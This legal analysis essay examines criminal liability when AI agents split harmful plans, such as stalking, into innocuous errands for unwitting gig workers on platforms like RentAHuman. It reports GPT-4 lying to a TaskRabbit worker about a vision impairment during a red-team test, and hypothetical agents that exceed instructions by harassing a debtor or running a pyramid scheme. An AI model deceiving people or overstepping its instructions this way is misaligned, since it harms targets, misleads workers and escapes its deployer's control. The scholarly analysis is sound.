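# Unwitting contributors to an AI-directed plan: task fragmentation, willful blindness and criminal liability

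## How a plan can be divided among people who do not know its purpose

An unwitting contributor is someone who helps carry out a harmful plan without knowing that it exists. Criminals have long relied on such people, such as couriers who carry sealed parcels. AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, could recruit them in large numbers through task fragmentation. This means dividing a project into small tasks for different people, so that no single task shows the purpose of the whole. Criminal law mostly punishes people for what they intended, knew or consciously risked, and lawyers disagree about who could be held criminally liable in such a case.

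JURIST's 2026 legal commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* gives a simple example. Someone who wants to know where a particular person goes every day, without going near them, tells an AI agent to find out all it can about that person's routine. The agent posts three errands. One worker notes what time the person leaves a certain building in the morning, a second photographs an address the person visits in the afternoon, and a third writes down which car is parked outside another address at night. Each listing looks ordinary and each worker reports one fact, so only the agent and whoever instructed it have all three.

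Any capable human assistant can split a goal into errands, as JURIST concedes. An AI's advantage is speed, since it can write hundreds of small tasks for hundreds of anonymous workers in the time a person takes to write one email. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a more violent example, a terrorist attack for which separate workers buy a backpack, rent storage space and buy tickets to a sporting event. These tasks are all lawful, as is standing on a pavement and writing down a time, so a worker's guilt depends almost entirely on their state of mind.

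### One worker and five levels of fault

The worker who watches the building in the morning may know the plan's purpose, suspect it, or have no reason to suspect it, but does the same task for the same fee in each case. The knowing worker has learned from the agent's messages that the client means to follow and frighten the target. The suspecting worker has not learned this, but the listing requires the watcher to come five mornings in a row and stay out of sight. This worker thinks somebody is probably stalking the target and could ask, but does not. The unsuspecting worker has read a listing about a delivery company that wants to know when to catch a customer at the door, and nothing in it would trouble a reasonable person.

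Lawyers call the mental state that an offence requires its mens rea. The best-known American definitions are in section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962. The Code is a model statute, so it binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. Section 2.02 is directed mainly at legislatures, as Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains, and was meant to replace vague old words, such as "maliciously", with four defined terms. New Hampshire's criminal code uses the same four terms, in a chapter reproduced in the New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), a law review article, the Model Penal Code has influenced American criminal law most through its culpability provisions.

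Under section 2.02 a court assesses fault separately for each element of an offence, whether conduct, circumstance or result, so the definitions have to be applied to a particular offence. Suppose a statute forbids supplying a stalker with information about the victim's movements. The three versions of the worker are equally at fault for the conduct, supplying the information, because all of them meant to send in the report. Their fault differs for the circumstance that a stalker will receive it.

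Purpose is the highest level of culpability. A person acts purposely toward a result when causing it is their conscious object, and toward a circumstance when they are aware of it or believe or hope that it exists. A worker with a grudge who takes the job hoping that the client is a stalker therefore acts purposely toward that circumstance, even without being sure of it.

Under the Code, a person knows of a circumstance if they are aware that it exists, as the knowing worker is. They know of a result if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. The difference between purpose and knowledge is easier to see with results. If the offence were causing the target fear, a worker who wanted the target to be afraid would act purposely, and one who wanted only the fee but was practically certain that fear would follow would act knowingly. Neither would need to know that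 their conduct was illegal. An unwitting contributor is protected by ignorance of the facts, but ignorance of the law is a defence under the Code only if the statute makes it one or the person had a special reason to be misled, such as an official statement that later proved wrong.

Recklessness means being aware of a substantial and unjustified risk and taking it anyway. The suspecting worker fits this best. The Code also requires that ignoring the risk be "a gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would have behaved, given what the worker knew, so not every passing doubt is enough. This worker may also be willfully blind, which means suspecting that an incriminating fact is true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. Many courts treat willful blindness as knowledge.

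Negligence is failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. The unsuspecting worker is not negligent, since there was nothing to notice. If the listing again included the five mornings and the instruction to stay out of sight, a worker who read it all without giving it a thought would have missed a red flag, a feature of a request that would make a reasonable person suspect illegality. That worker would not be reckless, having suspected nothing. Missing the red flag would be negligent under the Code only if it were a gross deviation from reasonable care, so ordinary inattention is not enough.

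Strict liability requires no proof of a guilty state of mind, and it is the only level at which an unsuspecting worker can be liable. The Code, which calls it "absolute liability", allows it for minor offences called violations, and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly meant to impose it. New Hampshire similarly requires one of the four mental states for murder, felonies and misdemeanors, but not for violations.

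Liability therefore depends heavily on which mental state the statute names. Proof of a higher level always satisfies a lower one. If a statute requires knowledge, the knowing worker is guilty, but the suspecting worker is not unless the court accepts willful blindness as a substitute. If a statute names no mental state, the Code's default is that recklessness is enough and negligence is not, so the suspecting worker is guilty and the careless one is not. The unsuspecting worker can also rely on the Code's rule that a mistaken belief is a defence if it rules out the mental state the offence requires. A worker who honestly believed the story about the delivery company did not know of, or consciously risk, anything criminal.

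### Early versions of the idea

Writers on AI risk described unwitting contributors well before any AI system could hire one. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) uses a scenario to show how a very intelligent program without a body could still affect the physical world. In one step, the program finds someone online whom it can pay, blackmail or fool with a story into doing laboratory work. A person who is blackmailed knows that something is wrong, and a person who is paid may or may not know, so only the person who believes the story is fully unwitting. The plan is the program's own, so there is no human wrongdoer behind it.

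OpenAI released GPT-4 with a description of tests by outside researchers. According to Vice, the researchers worked at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In one test, GPT-4 got a real worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep automated programs out. The worker asked whether the client was a robot, and the model's answer was a lie. The AI Incident Database's *TaskRabbit worker* dates the case to March 2023.

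*The TaskRabbit example*, ARC Evals' fuller account of the episode, describes a less autonomous agent than many retellings do. The researchers' prompt told the agent to hire a human who would open an account for it with a CAPTCHA-solving service. The prompt also supplied a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with a $250 balance. The agent had no browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand. The agent wrote a listing offering $20, and a worker opened the account. When the agent tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and proposed passing it to a second copy of itself. A researcher replaced that proposal with a hint that the worker could solve the CAPTCHA.

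The worker solved one puzzle from a screenshot. When a second appeared, the worker asked, half joking, whether the agent was a robot. The agent wrote in its reasoning text that it should not reveal the truth and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, an excuse no researcher had written. The worker sent the second solution, but the puzzle had expired by the time the agent returned to the login page, and the researcher stopped the test. ARC Evals had allowed this much help to explore abilities slightly beyond those of models at the time.

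This case involved one worker, and the listing openly stated what the job was and what the service did, so it was not task fragmentation. It matters because the worker asked a question, received a plausible answer and carried on, whereas the suspecting worker outside the building keeps quiet. This worker's position is therefore somewhat closer to that of the unsuspecting one, although the question was about who the client was, not what the account was for.

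### RentAHuman

In 2023 the agent had to pass as a person on a site meant for people. Since then, entrepreneurs have built marketplaces designed to accept software as a customer. The best known is RentAHuman, which Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched on 1 February 2026 (Becher, 2026, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*). The company's profile on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator, *RentAHuman*, gives its purpose as letting agents communicate with people and pay them for work in the physical world. Its jobs have included taking photographs in shops, picking up supplies and recording household chores as training data for robots.

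A developer first connects an agent to the platform, either through a REST API (a standard interface through which one program sends requests to another) or through a server for the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for giving AI models access to outside tools). The agent can then search profiles by place, skill and hourly rate. If it finds a suitable person, it can message them directly. Otherwise it posts a listing, called a bounty, and people apply. People can also post bounties through a web page.

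The platform holds the client's money in escrow while the job is under way. The worker uploads proof, usually a photograph with a time or location stamp. According to RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, the client reviews this proof and then releases the money. When the client is an agent, it can check the proof and trigger the payment itself, as Becher describes. The three errands in the stalking example could therefore be listed, completed and paid for without any human reading the three reports together, except the person who wanted them.

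The worker sees little of the plan behind a task. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all 303 public listings on the site on 20 February 2026 for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. A listing has a title, a description, requirements, a location, a price and the poster's display name. It does not include the instruction that the agent received from its own user, and it need not mention other tasks that serve the same goal. A worker also cannot reliably tell whether a person or a program is hiring. Of the 303 listings, 99 came through one of the two software channels, and all 99 were labelled "human" in the poster-type field. The label is weak evidence either way, because a person can use a software channel and a program can operate a web page.

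Some agents do volunteer information about the client. Krook reproduces a listing in which an agent asks for somebody to meet "my human David" at the door of a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30, with a cold Pepsi. A worker who takes that job knows the client's first name and what to do, but not why David wants a stranger to bring him a Pepsi. Most people would not think to ask, though an errand with a harmful purpose could look much the same.

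The platform's home page now shows more than 787,000 profiles from over 100 countries, but far fewer jobs have been completed. In March 2026, the site had about 590,000 registered workers and some 11,300 active bounties, and Tani said more than 5,500 jobs had been completed, as Becher reports. Mehta and Deshkumar, who also found listings for fraud and other abuse, calculated that clients had filled between 0.3% and 1.1% of the places on offer, depending on the channel. The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered his services for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*.

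There are few jobs on the market, at least on these early figures, but the median listing drew 29 applications. Anyone with three small errands to hand out would have had plenty of applicants to choose from.

### Plans with and without a criminal behind them

The same three errands can arise in two ways. In JURIST's version of the example, a person uses the agent to learn the target's routine. Such a person, whom Krook calls the criminal user, intends the crime. Krook gives the example of a bank robber whose agent hires one worker to rent a van and another to teach lock-picking. Under the rule of innocent agency, the law treats someone who commits a crime through an unwitting person as having committed it personally, so the workers' ignorance does not by itself protect the robber.

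In the other case nobody intended a crime. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and finds some weeks later that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme and hired people to register the company and organise the meetings. Researchers call an agent misaligned when it pursues goals or uses methods that its user did not want. An article in JURIST makes the similar point that an agent with a broad goal can write a specific unlawful instruction that the deployer (the person or company that set it to work) did not write or review and could not have predicted.

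Suppose, in a variation on the stalking example, that a deployer asks only that a debtor receive a letter in person. The agent posts the three errands to learn the debtor's movements, then pays a series of strangers to wait outside the debtor's home every night until the debtor pays. The debtor would suffer much the same harassment as in the original example, but no human would have planned it.

Prompt injection is a third possibility, between these two. An outsider hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. The deployer is innocent, but the outsider meant the harm, so in criminal law this case is closer to the first than to the second.

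The evidence that each of these happens on hiring platforms is uneven. Mehta and Deshkumar saw direct signs of malicious people using RentAHuman and no sign of prompt injection. They found only hints of agents acting beyond their instructions, including a timed delivery in Barcelona, apparently David's Pepsi, and they could not rule out a person behind any of the accounts. Rogers found that human founders were closely managing some of the supposedly autonomous agents. Agents have gone beyond their instructions elsewhere. Krook cites one at the Chinese company Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency during training, which its task did not require, but it did not hire anyone to help.

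The worker outside the building cannot tell the two cases apart, because the listing can be word for word the same. The difference matters to a prosecutor who manages to trace the listing to the agent and the agent to its deployer. In the first case the prosecutor finds an instruction to spy on someone, and in the second a request to deliver a letter.

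## The view that nobody can be convicted

Krook argues that there may be nobody a court can convict for an AI-directed crime. The agent that was asked to have a letter delivered, and paid strangers to wait outside a debtor's home every night, is an example of what worries Krook. Writing mainly about English law, Krook takes each party to the crime in turn and gives a reason why a court would have to acquit them.

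### The argument by elimination

The workers escape liability because they lack knowledge. In *Johnson v Youden* (1950), which Krook cites, Lord Goddard held that a person who helps with somebody else's crime must "know the essential matters which constitute the principal offence" to be convicted as an accessory. The House of Lords has since approved that statement twice. A worker who waits outside the debtor's home for one night, with a letter to hand over, does not know that somebody else stood there the night before or that another will come the next night. The repetition makes the waiting harassment, and none of the workers knows about it.

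The agent has the whole plan, but no court can try it, because in law an AI system is software or property, with no legal personality and no mind that could be guilty. Krook's example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot in 2021 that he was an assassin and meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot replied "I'm impressed" and later assured him that he could do it. Under English law, very little encouragement is enough to make a person an accessory. In a 1997 case the Court of Appeal said that a husband who answered "oh goody" on hearing that someone intended to kill his wife would have done enough. Krook argues that a person who had written the chatbot's replies would therefore probably have been guilty. The judge in Chail's case found that the replies were part of the reason for his crime, but reached no conclusion on whether the chatbot was culpable.

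Krook argues that making AI agents themselves criminally liable, as some scholars propose, would be impractical. If a court punished one running copy of an agent, its user could open a new chat window and start again. If it punished the whole model, it would also penalise many copies that had done nothing wrong. Prison and shame also have no effect on software.

The deployer escapes conviction because the request was lawful. Someone who asks for a letter to be delivered may neither intend harassment nor be reckless about it. Krook doubts that even negligence would often apply, because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt and its user can foresee only some of them. A user who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will write and send one, but it is much harder to foresee that an agent asked to deliver a letter will station people outside a house every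 night.

That leaves the developer, who built a general-purpose agent and did not foresee this use of it. English courts are also reluctant to punish people for failing to prevent a crime. They have made an exception for people with power over the offender, such as a passenger who could have stopped a driver, but a developer is not present when the deployer types the prompt.

If all four points are true of the same crime, nobody is guilty of it. The argument is valid, so the dispute is over how often all four are true together and whether the law should accept each as an excuse.

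### How innocent agency moves guilt up to the planner

Courts have long convicted people who use unwitting helpers to commit crimes. The standard early authority is *Rex v Saunders and Archer*, from the 1570s. *The Poisoned Apple of Malice* (Crofts, 2013) reprints the original report. John Saunders wanted to kill his wife so that he could marry another woman. Alexander Archer advised poison and bought it, and Saunders gave it to his wife in a roasted apple. She ate a little and gave the rest to their three-year-old daughter, Eleanor. Saunders said that apples were not good for small children, but he let the girl eat it because he feared that people would suspect him if he took it away. Eleanor died two days later.

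The court held that Saunders had murdered his daughter. His wife had handed over the apple, but the report states that she, "because ignorant, is not guilty". It also justifies convicting him on the ground that he was the original cause of the death, which otherwise "would go unpunished". This reason bears directly on Krook's argument, because it shows that the rule came partly from the judges' unwillingness to leave a killing unpunished. The case is an imperfect precedent for task fragmentation because Saunders never meant his wife to pass on the poison. Crofts notes that lawyers still cite it for a different rule, transferred malice, under which an intention to kill one person counts when another dies instead.

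In *Regina v Cogan and Another*, a 1975 English Court of Appeal case, the planner chose his instrument deliberately. A man named Leak persuaded his friend Cogan, after they had been drinking together, to have sex with Leak's wife, who did not consent. Both men were convicted at trial, Cogan of rape and Leak of aiding and abetting it, so Krook is mistaken in writing that Cogan "was not charged". According to Quimbee's *Regina v. Cogan and Leak*, a summary for law students, the court convicted Cogan because his belief that she consented was unreasonable. The House of Lords then ruled in another case that an honest belief was a defence even if unreasonable, and the Court of Appeal cleared Cogan on that basis. It upheld Leak's conviction because Leak was "using him as a means to procure a criminal purpose". The House of Lords dismissed a petition against the decision, according to ICLR's *R v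 Cogan*, a law-report index entry.

The rule still stands after this correction, but workers can take less comfort from it. Cogan was convicted at trial, and his mistaken belief cleared him only on appeal, and only because a recent ruling in another case supported his defence. A worker who really was unaware of the plan may still have to persuade a jury of that.

American federal law states the rule in subsection (b) of *18 U.S.C. § 2. Principals*. Anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" is punishable as a principal if the act would be a federal offence had that person, or another, performed it directly. A note in the U.S. Code (2011) explains that this covers a person who brings about an essential part of the offence through "an innocent agent or instrumentality". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like*, subsection (a), on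 ordinary accomplices, requires two guilty parties, while (b) requires one guilty party and an innocent agent. Both apply only if somebody completes the offence.

Federal courts have read subsection (b) broadly. *United States v. Ruffin* (1979) concerned a statute against misusing anti-poverty grants that applied only to people connected with an agency receiving them. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that an outsider could still be guilty of causing an innocent insider to do what the statute prohibited. The planner therefore need not be someone who could have committed the crime alone.

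These rules apply easily to the original stalking example, in which the deployer tells an AI agent to learn a target's routine. The three workers are innocent agents, and the software is arguably an instrumentality. Dividing the job among thirty workers would not help the deployer if a prosecutor could prove what the deployer wanted and that the stalking took place.

The letter is different because innocent agency only attributes an ignorant person's act to someone who already has a guilty mind. It does not create a guilty mind. A prosecutor can trace the act of the stranger on the pavement back to whoever planned the errand, but the planner was the AI agent, which cannot be guilty. The deployer behind the agent wanted a letter delivered. Unlike Leak, who wanted the rape to happen and took steps to bring it about, the deployer wanted nothing unlawful and did not willfully cause the harassment,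 so subsection (b) does not apply either.

A deployer who orders one crime and whose agent commits a worse one falls between these two cases. Krook, relying on a 1985 decision, thinks the deployer would be guilty of the worse crime under English law if it was of the same kind as the one ordered and the deployer had foreseen it as possible. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that test in 2016 and now requires an intention to assist or encourage the crime. The deployer therefore has a better defence than Krook allows, and the gap in liability is somewhat wider.

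### Five scenarios and twenty outcomes

Krook applies the argument to five scenarios, including the misaligned agent that sets up a pyramid scheme and the criminal user who robs a bank. In the third, the user is unknown because they hid behind a shell company or used an open-source model that requires no account, and without the chat logs nobody can tell whether the agent followed its instructions. In the fourth, several users prompt one agent with no chain of command, and each may know only part of what the agent is doing. In the last, agents recruit further agents in branches that, like terrorist cells, have little information about one another, and each layer takes the crime further from anything a human asked for.

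For each scenario, Krook asks which of four parties would be liable. Krook's answers appear below, with "user" changed to "deployer" and "tasker" to "worker".

| Scenario | Deployer | AI agent | Developer | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned agent | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| Criminal user | Yes | No | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge or willful ignorance |
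| Unknown user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Group of users | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge or willful ignorance |
| Many agents | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Of 20 outcomes, Krook counts one in which somebody is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which the party is not liable. Krook concludes that there is a clear responsibility gap. Only eight of the answers are a plain no, but the totals are correct if "very unlikely" counts as a no and the two "unlikely" answers count as conditional.

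The tally overstates the gap because five of the nine "not liable" outcomes are for the AI agent. The agent would be counted as not liable even if the police had caught the bank robber with the chat logs. A gun or a getaway car is not liable either, but the robber can still be punished. Of the 15 outcomes for people and companies, one is liable, ten are conditional and four are not liable.

One of those four is the unknown user, who escapes because the police cannot find them. This is a serious detection problem, but a court would convict them if investigators found them and proved that they had intended the crime. Another is the developer in the scenario with many agents, where Krook's answer is only "very unlikely". The other two are the deployer and the developer of the misaligned agent, so the misaligned-agent scenario is the only one in which the law itself clears both deployer and developer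 outright.

In every scenario in Krook's table, the worker's liability depends on what the worker knew. Krook has good reason to leave that question open, but the table therefore doesn't show whether fragmentation protects workers. Krook points out that when the user is unknown, the worker may be the only person the police can identify, which gives them a strong incentive to find a way to hold the worker responsible. In that scenario, convicting the wrong person is as much a danger as convicting nobody.

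The cells also don't measure frequency. Each counts once, however common the situation is, so the totals would be the same if criminal users were behind 99 of every 100 such crimes. The row is a better unit than the cell, because a crime goes unpunished only if every party escapes. The criminal user's row contains no gap, because the deployer is guilty whatever the worker knew. In each of the other four rows everyone could escape, but only if the worker was ignorant and, in two of those rows, the deployers also lacked criminal intent.

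### Responsibility gaps and "hard AI crime"

The phrase "responsibility gap" predates AI agents of this kind. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. An operator who uses an ordinary machine as its manual specifies is responsible for the consequences, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the specification. A machine that keeps learning while it works disrupts this division of responsibility, because neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.

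In one of Matthias's examples, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a child. The parents did not tell it to gallop, and the manufacturer did not program it to. Matthias defines the responsibility gap as the class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control to take responsibility, and thinks it is unrealistic for society to give up such machines.

The robot pet resembles the agent with the letter, since both find a harmful way to pursue a harmless goal. But Matthias's examples are all accidents or errors, and his argument mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. People already accept that some harms are nobody's fault. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, and says that society bears the cost in such cases. He also allows that the maker of a self-adjusting lift might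 be responsible for selling it without properly warning of its dangers, even if the maker isn't responsible for a particular failure. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a later book chapter, argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap is not necessarily a problem.

Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, carry the idea into criminal law. A hard AI crime, as they use the term, is conduct by an AI agent that would be a crime if a human did it, in circumstances where no human is criminally responsible. It has four features:

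- The agent chooses its own means to a goal that somebody else has set.
- No human takes part in its decisions.
- The people behind it did not intend the crime and could not reasonably have foreseen it.
- If the offence requires a particular aim, the agent acted with that aim.

Their main example is a trading agent instructed to maximise profit. It learns by experience that spoofing is profitable, which means placing large orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can accept. Placing and cancelling orders is lawful in itself, and only the intention makes it market manipulation. They contrast this with the "flash crash" of 2010, in which Navinder Sarao set off huge losses on American markets with a spoofing program. Investigators traced the program to Sarao, and the intention was his, so existing law could deal with it.

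Like the trading agent's orders, the errands are criminal only because of their purpose. In ordinary task fragmentation, whoever devised the plan has that purpose. If Nerantzi and Sartor are right that software can form intentions in the technical sense, then in a hard AI crime the software has the purpose and no person does.

Nerantzi and Sartor do not regard the lack of a conviction as a defect in criminal law. They argue that a conviction expresses moral blame, which is fair only if the defendant could reason morally and had a guilty state of mind. If nobody meets that description, the event may be a tragedy, but no guilty person has escaped punishment. Krook, by contrast, calls the result unjust to the victim and a threat to the criminal justice system. On blame, Nerantzi and Sartor have the better argument, since an injustice to the victim is no reason to convict somebody who did nothing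 culpable. But both sides agree that deterrence is missing. Nerantzi and Sartor would supply it through a separate system of penalties for the AI agents themselves, which an agent would count as losses when it compares possible actions. This would work only on an agent that weighs gains and losses in that way, and an agent that follows written instructions through a language model may not.

The definition is also very narrow. It excludes any crime that the deployer could reasonably have foreseen and any crime in which a worker was culpable. Finding one such person shows that the case is not a hard AI crime, but does not refute the concept. The trading agent also acts alone, whereas when an agent has to hire people, each of them is a possible defendant.

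### Which premise each rival view denies

People who think willful blindness already covers much of the problem argue that not all the workers lack knowledge, because some will have guessed what was going on and deliberately not asked. Krook partly concedes this, writing that a "don't ask questions" approach might supply the guilty state of mind. The objection does not answer the argument as it applies to workers who suspected nothing.

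Those who want to punish carelessness can accept that the workers did not know, but they deny that knowledge should be necessary for a conviction. In their view, the law may punish a worker who missed an obvious red flag. Krook partly agrees, since the paper's proposed reforms include strict liability for workers where the risk is common knowledge.

The remaining view rejects the premises that the request was lawful and the result unforeseen. On this view, a person who releases an agent whose behaviour nobody can predict has already taken a risk, whatever the agent was asked to do. The Max Planck Institute's *AI Crime*, a description of a current research project, accepts that agents themselves cannot be punished but treats humans who carelessly delegate to them as potentially punishable.

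None of these three views requires the agent to be a legal person, so Krook's least disputed premise, that it is not one, matters least to the argument. The list of parties is easier to attack because it omits the hiring platform. Even if Krook were right to rule out every party on the list, the platform would still have to be considered.

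## The view that willful blindness already reaches those who suspected

Krook's argument depends on every worker lacking knowledge. Drug couriers have told courts for decades that they did not know what they were carrying, and some were probably telling the truth, since a trafficker has little reason to tell a driver what is in the car. American judges responded by counting willful blindness as knowledge. The leading case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the western states. The court thought that if only certainty counted as knowledge, juries could convict many couriers only by misjudging the evidence or ignoring the law. If the same rule covers people who take errands from an AI agent, the responsibility gap is smaller than Krook suggests.

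### How American courts define willful blindness

Jewell's errand was much like a listing on RentAHuman. In a bar in Tijuana, Mexico, a stranger who gave only the name Ray offered Jewell and a friend $100 to drive a car to Los Angeles. The friend refused and later testified, "It didn't sound right to me." Jewell accepted. According to a federal agent, he admitted thinking that the car probably held something illegal. He looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, found nothing, and assumed that border officers wouldn't either. He had noticed an empty space in the trunk but did not investigate it, and behind it was a secret compartment holding 110 pounds of marijuana.

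The trial judge told the jury that it could convict Jewell even if he was not actually aware of the marijuana, as long as his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid the truth. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction by nine votes to four. It reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that in ordinary speech people "know" things they are less than certain of. Some scholars dispute the first point.

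The court relied on section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code. Under that provision, a person knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. The definition does not require avoidance, so a worker who thinks it highly probable that the client is a stalker knows it for the Code's purposes, even if they never had a chance to ask. A worker who honestly believes the delivery company story lacks that knowledge, however gullible they are.

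Anthony Kennedy, then a Ninth Circuit judge and later a Supreme Court justice, wrote the dissent. He objected, among other things, that the trial judge had not told the jury that Jewell had to have been aware of a high probability of drugs. Kennedy gave the example of a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package. The child may decide to take it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent unless he is aware of a high probability that it contains drugs. Most people who do odd jobs are in the child's position. Someone who delivers a sealed envelope without asking about the contents is usually minding their own business.

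The Ninth Circuit returned to the subject in *United States v. Heredia* (2007). Carmen Heredia was driving her aunt's car through Arizona with 349.2 pounds of marijuana in the trunk, packed among dryer sheets to mask the smell. She had noticed a detergent smell and did not believe her aunt's story about spilled fabric softener. At trial she admitted suspecting drugs, but said she became suspicious only after the last exit before a Border Patrol checkpoint, when it was too dangerous to pull over.

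The Ninth Circuit upheld Heredia's conviction and reduced the test to whether the defendant was aware of a high probability of drugs and deliberately avoided learning the truth. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant did so in order to have a defence if caught. But a person who fails to investigate because of coercion, an emergency or the lack of any real choice has not deliberately avoided the truth. The jury was entitled to disbelieve Heredia about when she became suspicious or why she kept driving.

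The U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011) gave the test its present form in a dispute about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied a rival's fryer from a model sold abroad, which carried no American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not mention the copying. The Court held that willful blindness requires a person to subjectively believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it, and that Pentalpha had done both.

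This was a civil case, but the Court took its test from criminal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the ruling could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. Kennedy, by then on the Supreme Court, dissented alone. He objected that willful blindness "is not knowledge" and that the Court had not heard from criminal defence lawyers on the question.

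Suppose the statute against supplying a stalker with information about the victim's movements requires knowledge. The knowing worker, who has read the agent's messages, is guilty even without the doctrine of willful blindness. The suspecting worker thinks that somebody is probably stalking the target, and a jury would have to decide whether "probably" amounts to a high probability. The unsuspecting worker believes the delivery company is real and has not avoided learning the truth, so the doctrine does not apply.

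### Why recklessness and negligence fall short

In *Global-Tech*, the lower court upheld the verdict because Pentalpha had been deliberately indifferent to a known risk that a patent existed. The Supreme Court found both parts of that standard too weak, since a known risk may be well below a high probability and indifference takes no effort to stay ignorant. A person who is merely reckless therefore does not meet the test for willful blindness.

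Simons's law review article *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* compares two people who carry packages of drugs, one who is almost certain of the contents and one who thinks there is a 20% chance that the package contains drugs. Suppose a worker thinks there is a 20% chance that the client is a stalker and an 80% chance that the delivery company is real. Given what a stalker might do, taking the job could well be reckless. But 20% is not a high probability, so the worker is not willfully blind, and a statute that requires knowledge does not cover them.

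Simons describes willful blindness as recklessness plus a culpable motive for not finding out. Someone may have a good reason for staying in doubt, such as a justified fear of violence from the person they would have to question. Such a person can still be reckless for going ahead, but they did not choose ignorance to escape blame.

Careless workers are even further from meeting the test. The Ninth Circuit's *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, the wording the court currently recommends to trial judges, tells jurors not to find knowledge if the defendant was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish" or actually believed that the incriminating fact was untrue. A worker who read the instruction to come five mornings in a row and stay out of sight, but gave it no thought, is therefore not guilty of a crime that requires knowledge.

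Willful blindness is easiest to prove when the defendant admits having been suspicious. The Ninth Circuit (2018) approved a willful-blindness instruction for a courier named Cisneros, who had said that "of course" he suspected he was transporting drugs. Often there is no such admission, and the jury must infer suspicion from the circumstances, as in many money-mule appeals. Circumstances may be odd enough to support that inference. The Ninth Circuit (2017) affirmed the conviction of Jose Nava, who tried to bring two wheels of cheese from Mexico with methamphetamine hidden inside, after the trial judge had given the jury a similar instruction. A request to write down when somebody leaves a building is less strange, so it is probably weaker evidence of suspicion.

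### When silence counts as avoidance

The suspecting worker outside the building did nothing to stay ignorant except keep quiet, and it is unclear whether keeping quiet is a deliberate action. In *Global-Tech* the Supreme Court criticised the lower court for not requiring "active efforts" to avoid knowledge. Pentalpha had commissioned a legal opinion and withheld the one fact that would have made it useful, whereas Heredia had only kept driving.

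Simons argues that the Supreme Court glossed over this difference, and that neither *Heredia* nor the Model Penal Code really requires proof of deliberate avoidance. That is plainly right about the Code but more debatable about *Heredia*, where the judge told the jury that the defendant must have "deliberately avoided learning the truth". Still, a court that accepts driving on as avoidance would probably accept silence too, while one that insisted on active efforts would require more, such as a message telling the agent not to explain what the reports were for.

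Singapore's highest court, the Court of Appeal, set a stricter test in *Adili Chibuike Ejike v Public Prosecutor* (2019). Adili, an unemployed man from a Nigerian village, had agreed to take a suitcase to somebody in Singapore whose name he did not know. Two childhood friends promised him between 200,000 and 300,000 naira, roughly $1,300 to $2,000, and gave him false business cards and a false vaccination certificate. He did not ask what was in the case. Customs officers emptied it and found nothing, then saw a dark patch on an X-ray, cut open the lining and found two packets containing 1,961 grams of methamphetamine. The trial judge convicted Adili and imposed the mandatory death sentence.

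The Singapore Court of Appeal acquitted him. It held that prosecutors who rely on willful blindness must prove all of the following:

- The accused had a clear and well-founded suspicion of the particular fact.
- The accused had a reasonable way to check, and checking would have revealed the truth.
- The accused deliberately chose not to check in order to avoid the legal consequences of knowing.

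Adili had no effective way to check. He could have opened the case, but even trained officers had found nothing when they searched it by hand, and the friends he could have asked were hiding the drugs from him.

If other courts applied this requirement to errands posted by an AI agent, it would protect many workers who suspected a crime. A listing need not reveal the client's instruction or the other errands, so the obvious way to find out is to ask the agent. The agent may lie, as GPT-4 did when the TaskRabbit worker asked whether it was a robot. A worker could then argue that asking would have been useless, and the more deceptive the agent, the stronger that argument would be. That would be an odd result, because a worker who suspects a crime can turn down the job.

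The ruling may not go that far. Prosecutors in that case accepted that the man did not know the packets were in his suitcase. The Singapore Court of Appeal thought, provisionally, that a person who knows they are carrying something, suspects it is a drug and decides not to check would probably be willfully blind. The suspecting worker is closer to that person, since they know exactly what information they are handing over but not its purpose. The court also cited its earlier view that asking a question and receiving a false assurance is generally not enough to escape liability. A worker could also ask someone other than the agent. One who suspects stalking, for example, could ask the person they are watching.

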